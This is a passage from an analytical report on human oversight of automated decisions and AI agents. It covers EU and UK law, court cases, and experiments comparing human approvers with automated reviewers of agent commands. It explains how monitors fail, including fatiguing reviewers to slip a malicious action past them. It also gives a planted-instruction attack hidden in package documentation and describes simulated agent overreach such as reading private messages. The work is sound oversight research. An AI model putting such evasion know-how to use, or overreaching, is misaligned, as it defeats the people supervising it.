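They have not had to decide, because neither article applies yet. Both were due to cover the first high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed that date. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay partly to late standards and guidance and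 to the slow establishment of national authorities.

Some of the guidance is still unfinished. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which went out for comment in May, cover which systems count as high-risk, not how well a person must oversee them. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* explains that, under the draft, putting a human in the process doesn't remove a system's high-risk status, because it doesn't change what the system is for. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists further Commission guidelines to come on the general requirements for high-risk systems, risk management and quality management.

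An employer can't avoid the AI Act by having a recruiter approve every rejection, but that approval can change which rules apply under the GDPR.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

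The regulation thus allows for human involvement both before and after a decision. If a recruiter really decides each case, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. If the software decides under one of those two exceptions, the applicant can ask for a person to review the result.

The word "solely" gives companies an incentive to add a token human step. A recruiter could open the list of 300 rejections, select them all and click "confirm". The recruiter would then have approved every decision without considering a single applicant.

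European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines that they revised in 2018. As Metikoš (2023) summarises the test in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Uber and Ola cases, the human intervention must be more than symbolic and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The recruiter who confirmed the whole list may have had the authority and competence but didn't use them.

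This is difficult to enforce from outside. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that it remains unclear how much involvement is required, and that outsiders can rarely prove that a human really made a decision, since an applicant sees only the rejection email. Courts have responded by looking at how closely the outcome follows the software and by expecting the company to explain what its staff did.

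### SCHUFA: when the score settles the matter

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that only the bank had made a decision.

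Formally, the bank used the score to decide whether to refuse the loan. But the German court handling the case found that banks refused almost all consumer loan applications when the score was too low. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

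The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to somebody else. The applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling depended on how strongly the score influenced the bank, not on whether the score was right, so the legal test differs from a catch rate. A loan officer who carefully checks a very accurate system will agree with it nearly every time, and could have trouble showing that the score didn't determine the decision.

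*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that, in light of the SCHUFA judgment, a deployer can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act regulates how the provider and the deployer set up the oversight, but an overseer trained to recognise automation bias can still follow the software's recommendation without considering the case.

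### Uber and Ola: what did the reviewers do?

The Dutch cases concerned people who were supposed to check the software. Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. According to Uber, its software only produced the initial signal. A specialist risk team then investigated each case under internal protocols, and two employees had to agree before the company deactivated an account.

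In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court relied on Uber's explanation when it found that there had been "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found that Uber hadn't adequately explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. According to Turner (2023), a barrister's note on the rulings, the court did not consider the reviews "much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions still fell under Article 22, even though two people had signed off on each deactivation.

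The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that. The court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

The interview made the difference because it was a specific event in which a person could have learned information the software didn't have. It doesn't show that the interviewer judged the case correctly. Records of how often the risk team had cleared drivers flagged by the software would have been better evidence of effective control, but someone would still have needed to check whether the team had cleared the right people.

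The court ruled on the same day in two related cases, one against Uber and one against its competitor Ola. In the Ola case, according to WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers*, the drivers wanted information about a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and how the company allocated rides. One of the main questions was whether the automated decisions significantly affected drivers. Unlike the Uber case, the dispute did not centre on a review team.

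The human's role still mattered, because the court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading but reports that the court granted most of the drivers' requests across the three cases. An algorithm can be crucial to a decision even if a person makes the final choice, and the people affected may also want an explanation. The narrow reading gives companies another reason to put a person at the end of the process, since a real human decision frees them from this duty to explain.

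In a more recent case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers on suspicion of fraud, and had blocked others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The ground for the finding was the "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator, CNIL. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers.

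Uber has appealed. According to *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief. If the case reaches a full hearing on this point, Uber will probably have to explain again what its reviewers did.

### The UK test of "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has since changed the rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This wording puts into statute the European idea that a token step by a human doesn't count as involvement.

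The Act also made solely automated decisions easier to use. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a study of discrimination by AI, explains that UK law now allows them by default and mainly restricts those that use sensitive data, such as health information. Organisations must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The British employer could therefore let its software reject the 300 applicants if it used no sensitive data and offered these safeguards.

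A right to contest automated decisions shifts much of the human work to after the decision, and only for people who ask. An applicant who successfully contests a rejection may find that the employer has already filled the job. The safeguard is most useful when a decision can still be corrected long after it is made, as when a bank lowers a credit limit that it can later raise again.

What counts as meaningful? *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists several criteria. The reviewer should:

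- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If the recruiter examines 30 of the 300 rejections, the other 270 remain solely automated, however careful the 30 reviews were. A person also has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision. An organisation that wants to stay outside the rules on automated decisions therefore needs to come very close to authorising each decision individually.

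In one ICO example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. By contrast, it treats a bank's automated decision about a credit limit as solely automated if a person looks at the case only when the customer challenges it.

The lateness example is easy because the manager can understand the data and may know about a broken-down train. A recruiter reviewing a score based on hundreds of features has a much harder job. The ICO recognises that reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. It also tells organisations to record how the human took part. Such a record might have helped Uber in Amsterdam if it had shown real deliberation.

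The guidance on automated decisions isn't final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and a new body, the Information Commission, took over from the ICO on 30 September. On 13 November, its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator was also collecting evidence on AI agents until that date for a statutory code. Ministers can also define meaningful involvement through regulations.

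Clearer criteria may not prevent token reviews. *Unequal Uncertainty* reports criticism that the new UK framework is ambiguous and encourages such reviews. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes that organisations have been inconsistent in putting meaningful involvement into practice.

### Can people do what the rules assume?

The problem so far has been overseers who don't really review anything. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) makes the more fundamental objection that even people who try may be unable to do what the rules expect of them.

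Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does, while others protect the official's discretion to ignore the algorithm or require the official's involvement to be meaningful. All of them depend on people recognising and correcting the algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that the research evidence contradicts this assumption. People often defer to automated advice, and when they override it, they may replace a correct recommendation with a worse one.

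The second part of Green's argument is that when an organisation adopts a flawed system anyway, oversight rules can legitimise it, giving the public a false sense of security and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Suppose critics object that the hiring software underrates older applicants, and the employer replies that a recruiter checks every rejection. The recruiter sees one application at a time, so cannot notice a pattern across hundreds of them. The employer keeps using the software, older applicants keep getting rejected, and if the problem comes to light, the recruiter who approved the rejections is easy to blame. Rules on physicians' review of insurance denials and on human judgement in the use of weapons are open to the same objection.

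Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve these justifications. This would move the main burden from the individual official to the institution.

Defenders of oversight duties reasonably reply that the law can expose token oversight as well as encourage it. Without such duties, a company could run the software with nobody in charge of it. The AI Act gives the provider and the deployer separate obligations, so an employer can't meet its own duty just by naming a recruiter as overseer. If the recruiter lacks training or authority, the employer has failed to comply. The Uber ruling likewise held the company responsible, not the two employees who had signed off.

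This reply works less well when the employer has done everything on the list and the recruiter still misses the errors. The recruiter has training, authority and a working override button, but may lack the information needed to notice them. Assigning responsibility after the event also doesn't help the applicants the system has already rejected.

The other reply is that regulators can test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts two ways to do this. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button, a training course and a named overseer. This takes little effort but mostly establishes nominal control. Alternatively, researchers can measure how people perform with the system. In the hiring example, they could add 20 applicants whom the software has wrongly marked for rejection and count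 how many of those rejections the recruiter overturns. They would also need the false alarm rate, here the share of sound recommendations that the recruiter overturns.

These tests are expensive, and their results may not carry over. A recruiter who rescues 15 of the 20 during a quiet week with an observer present may do worse with 300 cases and a deadline. The provider may also update the software, which can change the errors it makes and leave it unclear when to repeat the test. *How to Test for Compliance* describes these as serious obstacles, along with the vagueness of the legal standards.

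Testing would nevertheless answer much of Green's objection, since Green also wants evidence that oversight works before an agency relies on it. The AI Act's requirement of "effective" oversight could support such tests, but Article 14 doesn't require a test or set a pass mark. If regulators accept checklists, a company could comply without finding out how many errors its overseers miss.

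## What theory predicts about attention, rare dangers and time to intervene

Engineers faced a version of Green's problem decades earlier, in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Automatic controls had taken over much of the work, and the remaining operators were supposed to step in when something went wrong. The reasoning from that period still predicts much about when someone who approves or monitors an AI system's actions will prevent harm.

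### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that a designer who automates a process because human operators are unreliable still leaves them the tasks the designer can't automate. The operators have to watch the automatic system and may have to take over if it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. After a long spell of monitoring, a once-experienced operator may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. The process is also likely to be behaving abnormally when the operator takes over, so controlling it takes more skill than usual. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A developer who returns to an agent after an hour and finds a permission prompt has had no such preparation.

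Monitoring is no easier, since experiments cited by Bainbridge show that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when it breaks. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as Bainbridge observes, and clicking "allow" takes even less thought.

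Bainbridge also describes the monitor's job as "an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because it makes faster and better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. This argument applies less well to AI agents. Bainbridge was writing about computers that followed fully specified rules, whereas an agent can misread a vague request. The user may recognise that mistake at once, even when the agent is the better programmer, but only if they are looking at the right command at the right moment.

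### When approval prevents more harm

Three numbers, each between 0 and 1, are enough for a simple comparison of approval and monitoring:

- **h** is the share of dangerous actions that a person stops when every action needs approval.
- **d** is the share of dangerous actions that a person detects when monitoring.
- **r** is the share of the loss that the person can still prevent or undo after detecting the problem and reacting to it.

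If every dangerous action would cause the same loss, approval prevents a share h of the total and monitoring prevents d × r. Approval therefore prevents more harm when

h > d × r

Suppose an agent starts sending 1,000 wrong invoices at ten a minute, and the user stops it after 20 minutes. By then 200 invoices have gone out and 800 have not, so r is 0.8. If the agent sends all 1,000 in one second and nobody can recall them, r is practically zero.

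If approval stops 14% of dangerous actions and monitoring detects half of them, monitoring prevents more harm whenever r is above 0.28, as it would be when deleted files go to a recycle bin. When r is practically zero, approval prevents more harm even if the approver stops few dangerous actions and monitoring detects all of them.

Bainbridge similarly concluded that operators can shut a process down by hand if they can safely leave it for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says nobody should build the plant.

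An organisation can also combine approval and monitoring. If monitoring detects dangers that the approver missed as often as it detects dangers in general, the two together prevent h + (1 − h) × d × r of the loss. With the figures above and an r of 0.5, that is about 36%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the monitor may miss some of the same dangers as the approver.

The inequality leaves out the demand on people's attention. It also assumes that h and d are fixed, although both depend on how many actions a person has to look at and how few of them are dangerous.

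### Ten dangers in 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a person spends five seconds deciding whether to approve each one. Reviewing them all would take about 14 hours. At the 14% catch rate that Anthropic measured in its experiment with paid testers, the person would stop one or two of the ten dangerous actions.

An automated reviewer with the 83% catch rate and 0.4% false alarm rate from Anthropic's March test would flag about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person checking those 48 flags would have far less to read, but five out of six would be false alarms.

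This proportion depends heavily on the assumed danger rate:

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1 | about 1 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) described the same problem in devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Because crashes are rare, only a small proportion of warnings may be real, even if the device is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate. Drivers dislike false warnings, which makes the real ones less effective.

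The more cautious first stage of Anthropic's reviewer, used alone, would flag about one more of the ten dangerous actions. It would also flag about 850 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the actions it flagged would be dangerous.

Whether catching the extra failures is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value, calculated from the miss and false alarm rates of each, the benefits and harms of their decisions, and the probability of a failure.

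In our example, the full automated reviewer working alone would miss 1.7 dangerous actions on average and block 40 harmless ones, while the person would miss 8.6 dangerous actions. Even if the person never refused a harmless action and we ignored the person's 14 hours, the automated reviewer would be the better choice if one missed danger did more harm than about six false alarms. That condition is easy to meet when a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once and a company could lose its database to a missed danger. The comparison is rough, though, because the two catch rates come from different sets of dangerous actions.

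### Why people miss rare dangers

People tend to miss a larger share of dangers when dangers are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched for a target among other items. When the share of trials containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners, so training doesn't remove it.

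One explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they start to demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this using signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well someone can tell targets from other items) from the criterion (how much evidence they need before saying "yes"). Studies consistently find that rarity mainly changes the criterion. Feedback can strengthen the effect, because a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers teaches people to expect nothing. A user who approves hundreds of commands and sees nothing break may likewise come to expect no problems.

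Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Their 60 participants each looked for a coloured T among L shapes in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. Participants received no feedback on their answers, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the criterion matters more when people do.

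If reviewers miss rare dangers mainly because their minds wander, breaks and shorter sessions should help, but if the main cause is that their criterion for reporting a danger is too strict, they need to encounter more dangers. In earlier experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, a short block of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards.

On either account, a person should do better with the 48 flags than with all 10,000 actions, because there are fewer to read and one in six is dangerous instead of one in a thousand. The size of the improvement is less certain, because these experiments mostly used images, and judging a shell command also requires knowing what the command does.

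### When extra prompts make a system less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. Let n be the number of actions the person has reviewed so far, C the number they can review before tiring, and q(n) the probability that they catch a dangerous action at that point:

q(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 reviews. After that, the probability of catching a danger falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60% at the 45th review and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

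Turan combined this formula with risk scores for 125 actions and varied how risky an action had to be before the system asked the reviewer. With a capacity of 25, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about the riskiest 64% let through 42%. With a capacity of 50, the best policy was to ask about 72% of the actions, which let through 22% of the dangerous ones instead of 39%. Asking less often keeps the reviewer from tiring and approving dangerous actions, but a system that asks too seldom allows them by itself.

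In our earlier example, with a capacity of 25, the formula predicts that a person who reviews all 10,000 actions would catch about two of the ten dangerous ones. Someone who reviews only the 48 flagged actions would recognise about seven of the eight dangerous ones among them. If that person has the final say, they would wrongly release the eighth, which the automated reviewer alone would have blocked. The benefit of asking the person is that they can also release harmless actions that were flagged.

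An attacker could tire the reviewer with many harmless actions and hide a malicious one among them. In Turan's simulation, when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, this attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When the system sent 26%, the chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Turan presents all this as a modelling result. The drop in safety follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has fitted the formula to real people. Under the formula, fresh reviewers make no mistakes and tired reviewers never recover with rest. The percentages are also unlikely to carry over to ordinary work, because about two thirds of the 125 test actions were dangerous.

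Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test in which sending people selected cases improved detection of covert misbehaviour by about 15% over having them check everything, at the same false alarm rate. But this was a single comparison at one setting.

### How agents push people out of the loop

Turan's reviewer tires over a series of prompts. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people also become worse overseers over months of using agents. Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than users can review them, so users skim. As the agent does more of the work, users get less practice and become less able to judge the agent's work.

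Bainbridge had already made the argument about loss of skill, but Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop through training. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and may count a user's approval as a sign of success. A tired user might approve a plan because its summary is fluent and confident. If the developer then trains the model on that approval, later versions may produce more summaries that are easy to skim and approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential loop and don't demonstrate that it has happened in any product.

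Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by noting that search engine users evaluate a document, whereas people overseeing an agent must authorise an action while keeping track of a plan with many steps. This is a good reason to expect overseeing an agent to be harder, but it doesn't establish that users' skills will keep declining. The evidence for that is weaker and includes self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people who used a language model to write essays.

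Their proposed remedies include having users record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, letting users review related actions as a batch, rotating overseers between tasks, and testing overseers with planted errors. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a system's failure rate would make operators distrust it, so planted errors would have to be infrequent or clearly explained afterwards. But they would let an organisation estimate h directly.

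### Asking only about actions that nobody can undo

The inequality suggests saving attention by letting the agent act freely when r is high and having it ask for approval when r is close to zero. If irreversible actions made up 0.8% of the total, the share Anthropic found in its usage records, the person in our example would see 80 prompts instead of 10,000. They could review them all in 80 minutes, spending a minute on each.

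Somebody first has to identify the irreversible actions. If the system recognises a share s of the dangerous ones, approval stops s × h of all dangerous irreversible actions. If fewer prompts raised h from 14% to 50%, the system would need to recognise only 28% of these actions to stop as many as asking about everything would. But the other 72% would run without a prompt, and monitoring would find them too late to reverse the damage.

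In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tried to make this classification systematic by dividing actions into five classes: those with no effect, those a user can undo exactly, those a user can make good at a known cost, those that are hard to recover from, and those that are irreversible. A user can undo an action exactly only if there is a complete record of the previous state, the user has the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A message that someone has already read fails the last requirement even if the sender can delete it.

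The researchers classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, which lets a tool's maker label it, for example as read-only or destructive. Of the 481 tools with comparable labels, 118 had labels that implied a different class from the one the researchers chose. For 61 of those, the difference decided whether the agent would need approval. The researchers would have required approval for 20 tools that could run without it under the makers' labels, and would have let the other 41 run without the approval those labels required.

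The researchers' own classifications may also be wrong. When one of them reviewed 148 of the tools using suggestions from an AI system, only 75 ratings stayed the same. Most of the others moved to a less reversible class.

Classifying actions carefully also didn't keep the number of prompts low. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs on benchmark tasks. The rules required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 actions, or 22%, slightly more than a simple rule that required approval for any action that changed data. Their rules require approval for every action that a user can't undo exactly, including those a user could make good at a known cost, and for some that might leak data. At that rate, the person in our example would face about 2,200 prompts instead of 80.

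A tool's name is often not enough to classify an action. Anthropic notes that uploading code can be routine or a leak depending on whether the destination is private or public. Seeing the command itself may not be enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. A person who sees only that line can't tell whether they could undo the result.

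An action can also become harder to reverse after it is taken. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a later edit by somebody else, and then restored the saved original. This removed the agent's change but also erased the later work in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept both people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. For a shared document, r can therefore fall as colleagues keep working on it.

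Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, automated the decision to allow or block an agent's action. Before the agent changes anything, their program looks for a series of steps that would undo the change and scores the series by its weakest step. If the score is too low, the program blocks the action. People first have to specify by hand how each tool's effects can be reversed.

They tested the program with six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company, and stronger models often did worse. The strongest model's score on the airline tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.54. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, but they show that work can be lost when the program blocks every action it can't find a way to recover from. A system that asked a person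 instead might lose less work but would produce more prompts.

Developers can also increase r. Waghmare and Sufi allow a deployment to treat a private file edit as restorable if the software first confirms that it has saved the original. If the save fails, the edit returns to its stricter class and needs approval. In their file tests, the system withheld the edit every time it couldn't save a copy. This works for files and some databases, but a backup can't reverse the effect of an email that a customer has already read.

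## Experiments on approving actions one at a time

Whether approval prevents more harm than monitoring depends largely on h, the share of dangerous actions that people stop when every action needs their approval. In several experiments in 2026, researchers measured this share by planting bad actions among ordinary ones, and found values from 14% to 76%. Tiredness explains less of that spread than would be expected from the theory of approval fatigue.

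### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

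The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which an automated reviewer takes the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

People also did worse as they saw more prompts. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But in Turan's model a fresh reviewer catches everything, while testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Based on these figures, if a company cut the number of prompts until nobody was tired and changed nothing else, its users would probably catch about one dangerous command in six.

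The decline from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether 14% of testers read every prompt carefully or whether all of them read about one prompt in seven. An employer would gain by choosing careful people for the job in the first case but not in the second.

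### What the testers added to auto mode

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

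If either the tester or auto mode could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. Adding the tester raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but the tester has to answer every prompt.

A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses, but the testers did worse on the commands that auto mode missed. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). If the testers and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some commands were probably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous from the text alone.

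The result also depends on who makes the final decision. If commands had been stopped only when both the tester and auto mode objected, just 137 of the 1,053 (13%) would have been stopped. This doesn't predict what would happen if users could overrule the reviewer, because a warning would presumably make some of them look harder. But it shows how much protection a company could lose by letting an inattentive person run commands the software has blocked.

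### How far the result carries

The testers were paid to work in somebody else's code and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer about to wipe a database they had spent a year building might well read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder, so the artificial setting could have raised or lowered the rate.

A human approver's main advantage is knowing unwritten rules, such as whose files are off limits. The experiment also removed this advantage, because Anthropic's testers had no such knowledge of the code and the vendor chose commands whose danger was clear without it. It therefore compared people and software on the kind of danger that software is best placed to recognise.

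Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode refused only 0.4% of harmless actions in the March test, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain its score here, though that test used a different set of actions.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it sells Claude Code and promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models running for hours. It published the figures in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. In that post, Anthropic doesn't list the dangerous commands or say how the vendor decided when each would appear, so outsiders can't check how clear the dangers were.

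The day after the results came out, the programmer Simon Willison accepted their main conclusion, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But Willison pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. One example was a software package whose documentation tells the agent to download model files before running the tests, when the download program steals data. Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop that. A person looking at a permission prompt would have the same problem, since the command looks like ordinary preparation for a test. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

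These doubts are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%, because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to reach 89%. The experiment can't show how well people do when they understand what they are approving.

### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

Yan's 2026 study comes closer to that situation. The 113 participants, all living in the United States and none working in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's requests required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

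Every action came with a description in ordinary language. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people had an automated reviewer, which let some actions run and asked them about the rest.
- 35 people first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

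People who had to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Those with the automated reviewer blocked 53.9%, and those using their own rules blocked about 40%. People who decided on all 18 actions spent about eight seconds on each and still let 94% of the required ones go ahead, so almost nobody blocked overreach by refusing everything.

The automated reviewer in this study only sorted the actions. It let 8 run and sent 10 to the participant, including all 7 that were overreach. Participants then approved 46% of the overreach.

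If the reviewer had blocked all ten of those actions, no overreach would have gone through, but the user would have lost the airport ride, the removal of a promotional email and the deletion of a duplicate itinerary, all of which they had asked for. In this study, the reviewer let through most of the useful actions and nearly half of the unwanted ones.

This result doesn't show the improvement expected from giving people fewer prompts with a higher share of real problems among them. The automated reviewer cut the prompts from 18 to 10 and raised the share of overreach from 39% to 70%, yet participants blocked slightly less of the overreach. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

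### Why the users' own rules did worse

Standing rules let the user think about each kind of action once, without an agent waiting, which might reduce approval fatigue. In Yan's study, they reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they also let more overreach through than either of the other arrangements.

Participants wrote 140 rules and chose "ask" for 114 of them, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The "ask" rules postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act, and at that point people usually said yes.

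The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions between them. "Never" rules blocked 31, and "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants were asked to approve the remaining 199 and approved 133. They had therefore explicitly approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

For every one of the seven overreach actions, people who had written rules were the most likely to approve it when asked:

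| Overreach action | Approved when deciding on everything | Approved with automated reviewer | Approved after an "ask" rule |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
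| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The figures in the last column partly reflect who saw the prompts. People who wrote "never" for private information saw no prompts about private messages, so those who did see one were probably more relaxed about private information. That can't be the whole explanation, because even counting every action that a "never" rule stopped, 60% of the overreach still went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action.

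Yan can't say why. Perhaps people who have just set up a rule feel that the hard thinking is done and treat the prompt as a formality. The participants' stated preferences don't seem to have held them back. Before the simulated day began, some said the assistant should never take actions like these. When 56 such actions came up as prompts under an "ask" rule, participants approved 24.

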